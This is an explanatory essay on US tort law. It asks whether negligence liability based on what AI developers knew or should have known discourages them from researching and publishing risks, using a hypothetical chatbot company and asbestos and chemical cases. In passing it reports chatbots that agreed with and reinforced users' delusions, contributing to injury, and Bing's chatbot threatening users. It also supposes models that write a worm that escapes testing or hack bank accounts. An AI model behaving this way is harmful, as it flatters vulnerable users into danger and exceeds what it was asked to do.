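# Whether knowledge-based tort liability deters AI developers from studying and publishing risks

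## How negligence law treats what a developer knew or should have known

Tort law lets a person who has been harmed sue whoever caused the harm, usually for money. In the United States, judges have made most of it, state by state, and it applies to a new technology even without a statute. Its most general branch, negligence, imposes liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies today to companies that build AI systems.

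A risk is foreseeable only to someone who knows of it or could find out about it, so negligence cases often depend on what a company knew or should have known. Much of the evidence of what it knew comes from its own research. Some scholars conclude that liability punishes firms for studying their products. Others think that holding firms responsible for what they should have known gives them strong reason to investigate. A third group would make liability independent of knowledge.

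In a hypothetical case, a company called Alder runs a chatbot, and 20 million of its users talk to it for hours at a stretch. A year after release, two Alder researchers compare transcripts and find that long conversations worsen some users' delusions because the chatbot agrees with a false belief, the user elaborates on it, and the chatbot agrees again. They write a report recommending a safeguard that would interrupt such conversations. Alder's executives read the report and postpone the safeguard. Four months later, after several nights of talking to the chatbot, a user named Paul becomes convinced that his neighbors mean to kill him. He jumps from a second-floor window to escape them, breaks his back, and sues Alder.

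Real lawsuits look much like this. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California combined a group of suits against OpenAI into one proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more such cases on October 16.

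### Duty, breach, causation and damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that a negligence plaintiff has to prove four things, which vary little from state to state.

Negligence first requires a duty of care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes a general duty to avoid carelessly injuring other people or damaging their property. The duty covers emotional distress and purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Paul's broken back falls under the duty, but if he had suffered only months of terror, Alder might have owed him nothing under current doctrine. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap.

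Breach, the second element, means failing to take reasonable care. Causation is harder to prove than it sounds, because Paul must show that Alder's careless omission of a safeguard made a difference to his injury, not just that the chatbot fed his delusion. Under California's model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220*, the test is whether the defendant's negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. If Paul was already ill, Alder will argue that he would have jumped anyway. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), causation will probably decide negligence claims over chatbots. Damages, the last element, are the losses for which Paul wants compensation: medical bills, lost earnings, and pain.

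Foreseeability bears on more than one of the four elements of negligence. It helps determine whom a firm owes a duty to and what care was reasonable, and courts usually deny recovery for an injury that nobody could have anticipated. Judges also use the concept loosely. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable would seem unfair.

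A federal judge has touched on how closely the risk a firm knew about must match the harm that happened. Courthouse News's *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes a suit claiming that ChatGPT drove a mentally unwell man to violence. OpenAI asked to pause the case while a similar one went ahead in state court. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused, partly because failure to warn depends on the specific risks known to the defendant, and those may differ between self-harm and harm to others. He ruled only on timing, not on the merits. But if other judges reason the same way, Alder's report would help a neighbor whom Paul had attacked less than it helps Paul.

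Knowing that some users are at risk also differs from knowing that a particular user is. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Alder knows from its study that some users are at risk, and it might also have knowledge about Paul himself, because his transcripts are on its servers.

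### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of reasonable care in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is in breach if

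B < P × L,

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the harm to be expected without it. The precaution in dispute was a person in a position to notice trouble, which is not far from what a safety study is.

Some made-up figures show how a developer's knowledge affects whether it is in breach. Say Alder's report implies that one in two million of its 20 million heavy users will come to serious physical harm each year because of long conversations. That is ten people, and at an average loss of $1 million each, the expected harm is $10 million a year. The safeguard costs $3 million a year, mostly in lost usage. Even if it prevented only half the injuries, Alder would have skipped a $3 million precaution that was worth $5 million, and would be in breach. Before the report, Alder's staff had guessed that the risk was one in a hundred million. On that guess, the expected harm is $200,000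 a year, and doing without the safeguard looks reasonable. The study raised Alder's estimate of the danger fiftyfold, though the danger itself had not changed.

Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221*, jurors weigh what the defendant "knew or should have known" about the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of safety measures. Alder therefore cannot rely on its own low estimate of the risk if a reasonable developer would have made a better one.

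Few juries make calculations like these, and scholars disagree about how much of a developer's conduct courts will examine. Weil expects courts to ask only whether a developer used well-established safety techniques, not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have long been willing to find it negligent to sell a product that is too dangerous for anyone to use. If Weil is right, Alder's report hurts the company mainly because it names a specific, affordable fix, and a report that only described the danger would be less useful to Paul.

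### Actual and constructive knowledge

The phrase "knew or should have known" covers two kinds of knowledge. *Actual knowledge* is what a firm knew about a risk, and plaintiffs usually prove it from the firm's documents and staff. *Constructive knowledge* is what the law treats a firm as knowing because a reasonable firm in its position would have discovered it. A plaintiff seeking ordinary compensation can rely on either kind.

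Both kinds of knowledge appear most plainly in claims for *failure to warn*, in which the plaintiff says that a seller did not tell users of a danger it knew of or should have known of. For negligence claims, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222* (2025) requires the plaintiff to prove that the seller knew or should have known of the danger and that users would not realize it, and that a reasonable seller would have warned them. New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40C* partly defines "should have known" by requiring a manufacturer to keep up with reliable information that is generally available or reasonably obtainable in its industry. Plaintiffs in the AI cases plead both kinds of knowledge. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the complaint over the death of Zane Shamblin, a ChatGPT user, alleges that OpenAI gave inadequate warnings despite "actual and constructive knowledge"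 of how the chatbot's humanlike design affected users.

California recognizes a separate claim against a maker that learns of a defect after sale and fails to recall or retrofit the product (Judicial Council of California, *CACI No. 1223*, 2025). Alder's researchers finished their study a year after the chatbot's release. If a court treats the chatbot as a product, the study may create a duty to recall or retrofit it.

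### Strict liability and the state-of-the-art defense

Under *strict liability*, a defendant pays for harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. Courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and to some product defects. When Ramakrishnan wrote, no state court had clearly resolved whether software, such as a chatbot, counts as a product.

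Even under strict liability, a manufacturer's duty to warn usually depends on what it knew or should have known. Carl Anderson, an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, blamed his lung disease on asbestos and sued the manufacturers, which wanted to argue that nobody at the time could have known of the danger. The California Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991) that they could present that evidence. It ruled that a strict-liability claim for failure to warn requires actual or constructive knowledge, since otherwise a manufacturer would become "the virtual insurer of its product's safe use." In an earlier case, the court had given a more practical reason, that companies would hesitate to develop new products if later science could make them liable for risks nobody could have discovered.

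The manufacturers in *Anderson* wanted to raise the *state-of-the-art defense*, the argument that the risk could not have been discovered with the knowledge available when the product was sold. States treat this defense differently. New Jersey requires the defendant to prove that the danger was unknowable, while California requires the plaintiff to prove that the risk was known, or knowable in light of generally accepted scientific knowledge, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205* (2025). A minority of courts, including Hawaii's, have held the defense irrelevant to strict liability.

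In failure-to-warn cases, strict liability differs from negligence only in how it treats the seller's reasons for not warning. A seller that knew of a risk but reasonably judged a warning unnecessary has a defense in negligence but not in strict liability.

### How the study reaches the jury and what it proves

Paul's lawyers learn of the report only after they sue, during *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. They ask Alder for its tests, messages and presentations about long conversations and mental health, and they question the two researchers under oath. Alder's lawyers can withhold requests for legal advice but not ordinary research findings, and privileges for internal reviews are narrow. Since most viable tort claims settle before judgment, the report may raise the price of a settlement even if no jury reads it.

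It is powerful evidence of breach. It shows that Alder had *notice*, meaning the company knew of the danger in time to act, and it rules out the state-of-the-art defense for this risk. It also helps show that long conversations can worsen delusions in general, but not that they did so in Paul's case. However, Ramakrishnan notes that judges tend to require less proof of causation when a plaintiff has strong evidence of breach. In one well-known case, Judge Guido Calabresi allowed a jury to infer causation where the defendant's negligence had raised the chance of the kind of accident that followed.

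The report can also support a claim for *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the plaintiff. Courts usually require reckless indifference to others or conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk. Constructive knowledge fits that standard poorly, because a firm can't consciously disregard a danger it never noticed. This is the largest legal difference between a firm that knew and one that only should have known. The punitive damages section of Anderson's complaint against the asbestos makers, for example, alleged that they had specific knowledge from scientific studies and medical data.

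Paul's claim to punitive damages rests on what Alder's executives did after reading the twelve-page report. If they had installed the safeguard, the report would have been among Alder's best exhibits. OpenAI already makes this kind of argument in its answer to a suit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. The company cites its testing of GPT-4o, the model involved, as proof of reasonable care. The family also relies on the testing record, alleging that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

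### The same lawsuit without the study

If Alder never studied the risk, Paul can still win, but he has to prove constructive knowledge from outside evidence, such as psychiatric research, user complaints, press reports, and other developers' tests. He needs an expert to say what a reasonable developer would have found, and experts may be scarce because many people with the right skills have worked for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models. Punitive damages become less likely unless emails show willful blindness, meaning that executives deliberately avoided confirming what they already suspected. But a jury may regard Alder's failure to test as a breach.

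The missing study helps Alder less when the danger is well known. Once newspapers have covered dozens of users whose delusions grew as they talked to chatbots, any developer should know about the risk, and Alder's ignorance protects it from little except punitive damages. If only Alder's own data could reveal the risk, the study may decide the case. Without it, Paul has almost no evidence that Alder should have known, and under California's test the risk may not even have been "knowable."

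### Studying, recording and publishing

Liability might discourage three separate acts: studying a risk, writing down the result and publishing it.

A company that studies a risk gains knowledge of it even if nobody writes the findings down. If Alder's researchers had told their manager what they found and written nothing, the company would still have had actual knowledge, and Paul's lawyers could still have questioned all three of them. A firm that wants to avoid the knowledge, and not just the written record, has to avoid doing the study.

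Putting a risk in writing does not change Alder's obligations, but a dated report with a distribution list remains as evidence after memories fade and employees leave. A company worried about lawsuits could therefore keep studying its product but record less, or use vaguer language. Engineers would then have less of the detail they need to fix the problem, and Alder could no longer document its own diligence.

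Publishing the finding adds little to Paul's evidence, since his lawyers would get the report in discovery anyway, but it could help other families sue. Suppose Alder had described the finding in its *system card*, the document a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, tests and known risks. Families who had never connected a relative's breakdown with the chatbot might then do so, and their lawyers would have something concrete to plead before discovery begins. Publication may also count in Alder's favor as a warning if ordinary users would see and understand it, but that is doubtful for a technical document. Ramakrishnan points out that much of the pressure against disclosure comes from the market rather than from lawsuits, through damage to a firm's reputation and unwelcome public scrutiny.

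Publication also affects Alder's competitors. Once the finding is public, it is information reasonably obtainable in the industry, so a competitor whose chatbot does the same thing will struggle to argue that it could not have known.

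## The argument that liability punishes safety research

The claim that liability discourages safety research is older than the AI industry. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner made this argument about chemicals, more than four-fifths of which had no toxicity research. Manufacturers had several reasons not to test, but Wagner thought tort law gave them another, because a company that studied its product could end up worse off in court than one that did not.

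Her argument covers latent harms, meaning cancers and other injuries that appear long after exposure and could have many causes. It does not cover immediate injuries, or "signature" diseases, which are so rare that doctors can trace them to a particular substance. Victims can prove what caused these harms much more easily.

### Immunity for ignorance and penalty for knowledge

To win compensation, a worker who develops cancer 20 years after handling a solvent must show that the solvent more likely than not caused it. Courts differ over how much evidence they require, and some insist on epidemiology, the statistical study of disease in human populations. But every court requires some scientific research showing that the product can cause that kind of injury. A worker without such research will lose, no matter how careless the manufacturer was.

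The manufacturer can do this research more easily than anyone else. It knows what the solvent contains, while outsiders may not, because trade-secret law protects the recipe. It knows roughly who handles the solvent and hears their complaints. It can also test early, when changing the design is still cheap. Victims lack the money and time to do the research, and the federal government's testing program took six to eight years for each substance.

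A manufacturer that does no research can therefore expect that nobody else will do it either, and that victims will have no case. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance." The immunity exists in practice even though courts recognize a *duty to test*, the obligation to investigate one's product for dangers as part of reasonable care. A plaintiff who cannot prove causation gets nothing for a breach of that duty, and the tests the manufacturer skipped may have been the only way to prove it. For the same reason, a rule based on what the manufacturer should have known does little for the worker.

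When a company's study finds a hazard, it gives plaintiffs the evidence of causation they lacked, including plaintiffs who were exposed years earlier. Wagner calls this the "penalty for knowledge." A company that learns its solvent is hazardous, for example, can withdraw it but can't undo those earlier exposures.

Thorough testing might still be worthwhile if it gave a company some protection from liability. The state-of-the-art defense ought to do this, but Wagner doubts that manufacturers can count on it, because plaintiffs usually choose where to sue and can pick a state that rejects it. Even a single court can be hard to predict. New Jersey's supreme court allowed the defense in a drug case in 1984 and refused it in an asbestos case two years later. If a jury decides that a good testing program fell slightly short of the state of the art, the company loses the defense, and its tests have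 already produced evidence for the plaintiff.

Suppose the solvent has a one-in-ten chance of causing cancer, and that if it does, it will do $500 million of harm over the years it is on sale. Call the chance that someone notices the harm, traces it to the solvent and proves it in court the *attribution probability*. Say that this is 2 percent if the company does no research and 60 percent if a company study has found the hazard. A company that never tests then expects to pay

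0.1 × 0.02 × $500 million = $1 million.

A study costing $3 million, which is within the range Wagner gives for cancer testing, would be a bad investment for the company even before launch, although it could spare the public an expected $50 million of harm. Testing is an even worse investment halfway through the solvent's commercial life. If the study finds the hazard and the company withdraws the solvent, the solvent has already caused $250 million of harm, which the victims can now probably prove. The company's expected liability is 0.1 × 0.6 × $250 million, or $15 million, plus the cost of the study.

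The result depends on that 2 percent. If outsiders instead had an even chance of proving the hazard without the company's help, the untested solvent would carry an expected liability of $25 million. Testing before launch would then clearly save the company money, and so would the late study, at $18 million. Wagner says in a footnote that her reasoning holds as long as the manufacturer thinks nobody else is likely to do the research.

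Her account also gives companies reasons other than liability to avoid testing, so a shortage of testing does not prove that lawsuits caused it. Customers assume that products are safe and won't pay more for a well-tested one. Competitors can use a company's results without sharing the cost. Managers who skip a test may have moved to another job before anyone falls ill. A regulator who receives an alarming study may demand more studies or restrict sales, while a company with nothing to report attracts little attention.

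### Preventable and unanswerable uncertainty

Manufacturers are not to blame for everything unknown about their products. Wagner distinguishes *preventable* uncertainty, which persists because nobody has made a reasonable investment in research, from uncertainty about *trans-scientific* questions. The physicist Alvin Weinberg used that term for questions that can be asked of science but that science cannot answer.

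Whether a solvent gives rats tumors is a preventable uncertainty. In 1984 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, identified 33 laboratory tests that together give a rough idea of a chemical's danger to people. It thought as few as 11 could be enough for substances that reach people in only a few ways, and one or two for a first screening. How closely a result in rats carries over to humans is trans-scientific, because the experiment that would settle it would be unethical. A question can also be impractical to answer because the experiment would be too large. To show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to expose three million animals, keep another three million for comparison, and feed them all for up to two years.

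The figure of three million comes from a general formula. If a harm occurs at rate *p*, the chance of seeing no case in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. An AI developer can run that many trials much more easily than a toxicologist, since three million simulated conversations need only computing power. Developers can therefore answer some questions about AI that toxicologists could not realistically answer about chemicals. However, simulated users may not react as people do, which is much the same problem toxicologists have with rats.

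Alder, the hypothetical chatbot company, could learn whether long conversations worsen delusions by switching on its safeguard for a random half of its users and comparing the two groups. It could not learn from any experiment whether Paul would have jumped anyway. Wagner objects that courts make plaintiffs bear both kinds of uncertainty, even though the manufacturer could have resolved the first at modest cost.

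### "Bad documents" and the AI version of the argument

Writers on AI worry more about notice than about causation. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of tort suits to discourage the leading developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies on the same companies to discover those risks. He prefers negligence to other kinds of tort liability but thinks no change to the liability rules can fully solve the problem. He wants government institutions or independent experts to make sure developers investigate properly.

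Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley raise a related worry in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023). Some legal claims require recklessness, and a company might try to avoid those claims by not investigating what its model says or why. Even under negligence, a company might spend its money on boilerplate warnings instead of accuracy or safety. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) similarly describes companies hiding forensic findings after an accident to avoid creating evidence of negligence, which keeps others from learning what went wrong. Its evidence comes from cyber insurance, and the paper extends it to AI by analogy.

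Lawyers have long advised companies to be careful about putting safety concerns in writing. FindLaw's *Safe Communication*, a guide for businesses, warns about "bad documents" that an opponent could use in court. In one example, an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw, believing that this helps the company, but the email may later prove that the company had notice. The guide recommends raising such concerns by phone or in meetings, and sending anything written to only a few people. Arvin Maskin, a product-liability defense lawyer, gives similar advice in *The Next Step In Creating a Culture of Risk Avoidance* (2012). He warns that research staff focus on the technical content of their writing and overlook how it might sound in court. He cites a case in which plaintiffs used Sears engineers' recommendations for changing a baby exerciser to win $7.54 million from a jury.

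In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, the lawyers Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke describe red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its failures, as essential. But they acknowledge that companies have a reason to avoid the paper trail it leaves. They suggest that lawyers direct a separate line of testing, so that attorney-client privilege may cover the reports, and that only employees who need the reports see them. Disclosing even a summary could waive the privilege for the underlying findings, so they say it is safest to give regulators and the public nothing, or as little as possible. A developer that followed this advice could go on testing but would publish almost nothing. It could still be found to have known of the risks, because the privilege does not cover the underlying facts.

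The same legal literature also gives reasons to write things down. Maskin warns against a "document freeze," since missing records look suspicious and a company needs its own files to show that it took a problem seriously. He wants supervisors to record how they dealt with each concern. Haynes Boone's *On the Naughty List* concedes that a business can't avoid writing frank reports about problems with its products, though it can avoid unnecessary ones. Deleting records is also risky. In *The Documentation Paradox* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), bank lawyer Patrick Meson writes that Google incurred court sanctions over unmonitored automatic deletion. He adds that workplace AI tools now produce transcripts and logs by default, so companies accumulate evidence that nobody chose to create.

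The AI researcher Stephen Casper quotes FindLaw's engineer in *The 6D effect* and draws nearly the opposite lesson. He agrees that companies avoid recording risks, but points out that ignoring a warning becomes expensive once an employee has put it in writing. A single email could therefore make a company more careful, so he urges employees to insist on discussing dangers in writing. One of his examples is Ford, which lost a suit over a fatal crash because its leaders had ignored warnings about the Pinto's fuel system.

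Two readers of *The 6D effect* raised objections. One doubted that a written warning adds much, since an engineer who warned the chief executive aloud can say so in court. The other, an engineer who works on train systems, thought that emailed warnings can make companies too cautious. After someone pointed out in an email that drivers could sound their horns in a way that broke the rules, new trains got louder horns, which this engineer thought disturbed people living nearby without saving any lives.

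Casper's effect and the chilling effect can both be real. Executives decide whether to commission a study, but they can't easily stop an employee from emailing a warning. Fear of being put on notice should therefore reduce planned research more than it reduces spontaneous warnings.

### How well the argument fits AI

Wagner's first step, the difficulty of proving causation, is much weaker for the chatbot injuries now in court. A cancer caused by a solvent may be indistinguishable from any other, but a chatbot leaves a dated transcript of everything it told the user, which the family may find on the user's own account. Families can also ask for logs in discovery. Williams Mullen's *AI Tools, Legal Advice and the Limits of Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026) explains that AI chat logs may be discoverable if they are relevant and not privileged. The transcript does not show what the user would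 have done without the chatbot, and the developer's research could still matter a good deal on that question. But the transcript is enough to start a lawsuit, so a developer can't expect to avoid being sued by studying nothing.

Diffuse harms look more like latent disease. Relying on a chatbot for four years may make a student a worse writer, but no single conversation did the damage, and poor teaching or lack of interest could also explain it. Proving the cause would require comparing many users with similar people who used the chatbot less, and the developer holds the usage records. The same goes for emotional dependence. But unlike Wagner's cancer victims, the student would probably recover nothing even with perfect proof, because negligence law rarely covers purely emotional or financial harm. A study of lost skills might embarrass the developer or attract a regulator, but it would add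 little to the developer's tort liability.

The argument should therefore apply most strongly to serious physical injuries that only data on many users can reveal. Suppose a chatbot slightly raises the suicide rate among millions of lonely users, most of whose transcripts contain nothing alarming. Courts compensate families for such deaths, but a family would have no reason to suspect the chatbot until somebody compared suicide rates. A developer that made the comparison could go from almost no liability to a great deal.

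Outsiders can also do more research on AI than on the chemicals Wagner discusses. Anyone with an account can test a released chatbot without knowing how the company built it, and the results may show both that a danger exists and that the developer should have found it. Ignorance therefore gives developers little protection from liability for failures that show up in conversation, but more when the evidence is in usage data or unreleased models.

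Developers in the AI cases also face a penalty for knowledge, but it differs from the one in Wagner's cases, where the study proves causation and the company pays for past harm whatever it does next. In the AI cases, the study mostly shows that the developer had notice of the danger, and a developer that responds promptly can use the study in its defense, as Alder could have done. The penalty is harsher when a danger has no known fix, because the developer must either withdraw a profitable product or keep selling it with proof in its files that it knew of the danger. Other researchers would also gain most from seeing the results on these dangers.

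The last step in Wagner's argument, that exemplary testing earns no reliable protection, may fit AI better than it fits chemicals. Toxicologists had a standard list of tests, whereas courts have barely begun to consider how much testing a reasonable AI developer would do. Methods also change so quickly that a testing program that was thorough at release may look inadequate by the time of trial.

### What the argument predicts

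If Wagner is right, companies that are free to choose should test less for latent hazards than for immediate ones, and less for hazards that only they can detect than for those that outsiders could demonstrate. Low testing for all kinds of hazards would be weaker support, since cost alone could explain it. If companies tested just as little where nobody could sue them, that would be evidence against her argument.

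A sharper test is how a company changes its research after lawsuits use its internal findings as evidence, as has happened to Meta. If liability deters risk research, the company will cut back its work on the disputed risks, or move it under lawyers' control, more than it does with its other research. A company that cut all its research equally may have been saving money.

The AI version of the argument also implies that liability should deter publication more than private study, because a developer can't fix a problem it hasn't found, but can often fix one without telling anybody. Concern for reputation is a serious rival explanation for why developers don't publish. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, and attributes the silence to public relations.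 Similarly, *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) predicts that polluters will spend money discrediting public research into the harm they do, but a company worried only about its image would do that too.

Legal protection makes it easier to separate these motives. If fear of lawsuits holds research back, a rule that keeps findings out of court should lead companies to investigate more, and extending it to published findings should lead them to publish more. If nothing changes, something other than liability was holding them back. The argument would also be much weaker if a developer facing large lawsuits over a particular danger kept studying it and published unflattering results that no law required it to disclose.

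## The argument that "should have known" liability forces developers to look

If Alder were liable only for dangers its staff had noticed, it could minimize its liability by noticing as little as possible. A constructive knowledge standard removes that incentive, because a company that skips the research is still liable and loses the chance to fix the problem. A rule with this purpose is called *information-forcing liability*, because it makes the party that can most easily learn about a danger pay for not knowing about it.

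People who hold this view can accept most of what Wagner says about cancers whose cause victims can't prove. But the same rule should push companies to do research where victims have a fair chance of proving what hurt them.

### The duty to test

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. He knew that asbestos dust was bad for him, but he and his co-workers told one another that it dissolved in the lungs. The dust gave him asbestosis, an irreversible lung disease, and then mesothelioma, a cancer. He sued eleven manufacturers and died before the trial. The jury put the damages at $79,436. The manufacturers still in the case appealed, arguing that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968.

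In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit rejected that argument and upheld the verdict. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. They must keep up with the science and test their products, and the greater the danger, the more research they must do. They may not wait for others to "sound the hue and cry." None of these manufacturers had ever tested how its products affected insulation workers, or checked whether workers were breathing more dust than the limits industrial hygienists had recommended since 1947.

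Asbestos research shows why reading the literature was not enough. A 1945 survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95 percent of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and doctors usually can't diagnose the disease until ten to twenty years after exposure begins. In 1965, a team led by I. J. Selikoff reported on 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union. Nearly half had signs of asbestosis, as did more than nine in ten of those with over 40 years' experience. A manufacturer that read the 1945 survey might have felt reassured, but following workers for long enough would have revealed the danger.

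*Borel* is weaker authority when nobody else has studied the product. An expert testified that dozens of articles on asbestos and its effects had appeared before 1935, so the jury could have found the danger foreseeable without any duty to test. Another limitation is that the verdict was for failure to warn under strict liability, although the court said that foreseeability works there much as it does in negligence. The jury cleared two manufacturers of negligence but held them strictly liable for the same missing warning, a result the court called puzzling but let stand.

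Massachusetts's highest court later said in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare* (1998), a breast-implant case, that a seller need not warn of risks that were unforeseeable or that reasonable testing before sale could not have revealed. A seller that skipped a reasonable test therefore can't excuse its failure to warn by saying it didn't know about a risk that the test would have revealed.

### Willful blindness

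The U.S. Supreme Court gave the standard definition of willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied everything but the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer abroad, where the product carried no U.S. patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it had copied SEB's design. He found none, and Pentalpha began selling its fryers to American retailers. When SEB sued it for inducing the retailers to infringe, Pentalpha said it had not known of the patent.

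The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, requires that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness, which means knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, which means not knowing of a risk one should have known about. It rejected a lower court's looser test, "deliberate indifference to a known risk," partly because that test required no active effort to avoid the truth. Pentalpha still lost under the stricter test.

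According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the Court had never before applied this criminal-law doctrine in a civil patent case. Applying it to an AI developer would extend it further. For a plaintiff like Paul, the doctrine would matter mainly to a claim for punitive damages.

If Alder's executives had read many complaints about delusions and then canceled the transcript study because they expected bad results, their conduct would fit the Court's definition well. It might also fit if they had hired outside testers and concealed from them the feature that worried the staff, much as Pentalpha misled its lawyer. But if nobody at Alder had ever proposed a study, there would have been no deliberate act of avoidance. The doctrine therefore gives companies more reason to finish studies they have begun than to begin new ones.

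### How research helps a defendant

Developers already rely on their research in court. In every case Ramakrishnan found in which an AI developer answered a suit over a model's dangerous behavior, the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in its answer to the Raine family. None argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behavior. A developer that had tested nothing could not claim to have taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that claimed it had been unable to reduce the risk of egregious behavior, but released the model anyway, would invite punitive damages.

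These are pleadings, so they show what defense lawyers expect to persuade a jury, and those lawyers may be wrong. Plaintiffs also attack the quality of the testing. One complaint over a killing alleges that Microsoft, through a joint safety board, approved GPT-4o's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. A developer that hurries its testing may give plaintiffs evidence that it had notice of a risk, but gain little evidence that it took care.

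Research also lets a company fix a danger before more people are hurt, which matters more than any later legal defense. If a fix is impossible or too expensive, the company can at least warn users. Because of its study, Alder could have warned users and their families that long conversations may worsen delusions, rather than telling users only that chatbots make mistakes.

Insurers could reward research too. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that insurers might charge careless developers more, and that a higher premium today could influence a company more reliably than a lawsuit that may never come. But the researchers could not tell from public records whether the leading developers had such insurance, and they note doubts about how closely insurers monitor their customers.

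Ramakrishnan adds that negligence liability gives people inside a company who want more testing a financial argument for it. The general counsel can tell its leaders that matching or exceeding the best testing practices will give the company some protection from a ruinous judgment.

### What reasonable care may already require

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case that documentation protects developers. They want developers to record, throughout development, their safety measures and every new capability they discover. They argue that a company with such records can prove that it took care and faces less uncertainty about what it might owe.

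Their legal argument begins with a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Courts can therefore demand more than an industry's usual practice. Kierans and colleagues argue that a court could look for reasonable practice in the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. The framework's accompanying guidance suggests that developers plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risks. In 2023, leading companies promised the White House that they would work toward shared standards, and the promise named this framework as an example. Kierans and colleagues therefore conclude that those companies are probably already in breach if they have no such plan.

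That conclusion is too strong. The agency lets companies apply the framework as best suits their needs, and the plan to halt is only a suggested action. A plaintiff would also have to show that having the plan would have prevented the injury.

Their evidence that documentation lowers liability comes from other industries. They cite research on nuclear operators, which drew partly on work with judges, attorneys and insurers and found that well-documented governance can significantly reduce liability and make insurance and financing easier to get. But nuclear operators have to satisfy regulators whatever the courts do, so they can't avoid trouble by keeping no records, an option AI developers often have.

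Van der Merwe and colleagues claim, more modestly, that existing negligence law plausibly covers three kinds of carelessness by developers. In their first example, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal uses a released model to build a worm, and the company's negligence includes its failure to carefully evaluate, before release, how criminals might misuse the model.

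They also explain that a developer would struggle to claim it never imagined such misuse, because many experts have warned of it and many of the companies have acknowledged the possibility. Courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, so each developer that adopts a test makes it riskier for the others not to use it. Companies fear that investigating will create evidence against them, so the article suggests that legislatures could require the investigations or treat them as evidence of reasonable care.

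### Courts that reject a separate claim for failure to test

Bexis (2007), who blogs about drug and device litigation from the defense side, objects that a separate duty to test would destroy the state-of-the-art defense. A plaintiff's lawyers could always say that one more test would have revealed the risk in time to prevent the injury.

Most courts seem to agree that failure to test is not a separate claim. Bexis lists more than 50 decisions, beginning in 1972, that refuse to let plaintiffs sue for failure to test alone. A federal district court in Utah described the same pattern in 2023. In *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle* (1989), a case about an intrauterine device, the court gave the usual reason. Companies test products to find dangers, which they can then remove or warn about. Skipping a test injures nobody unless it leads to a product with a defective design, a manufacturing flaw or an inadequate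 warning.

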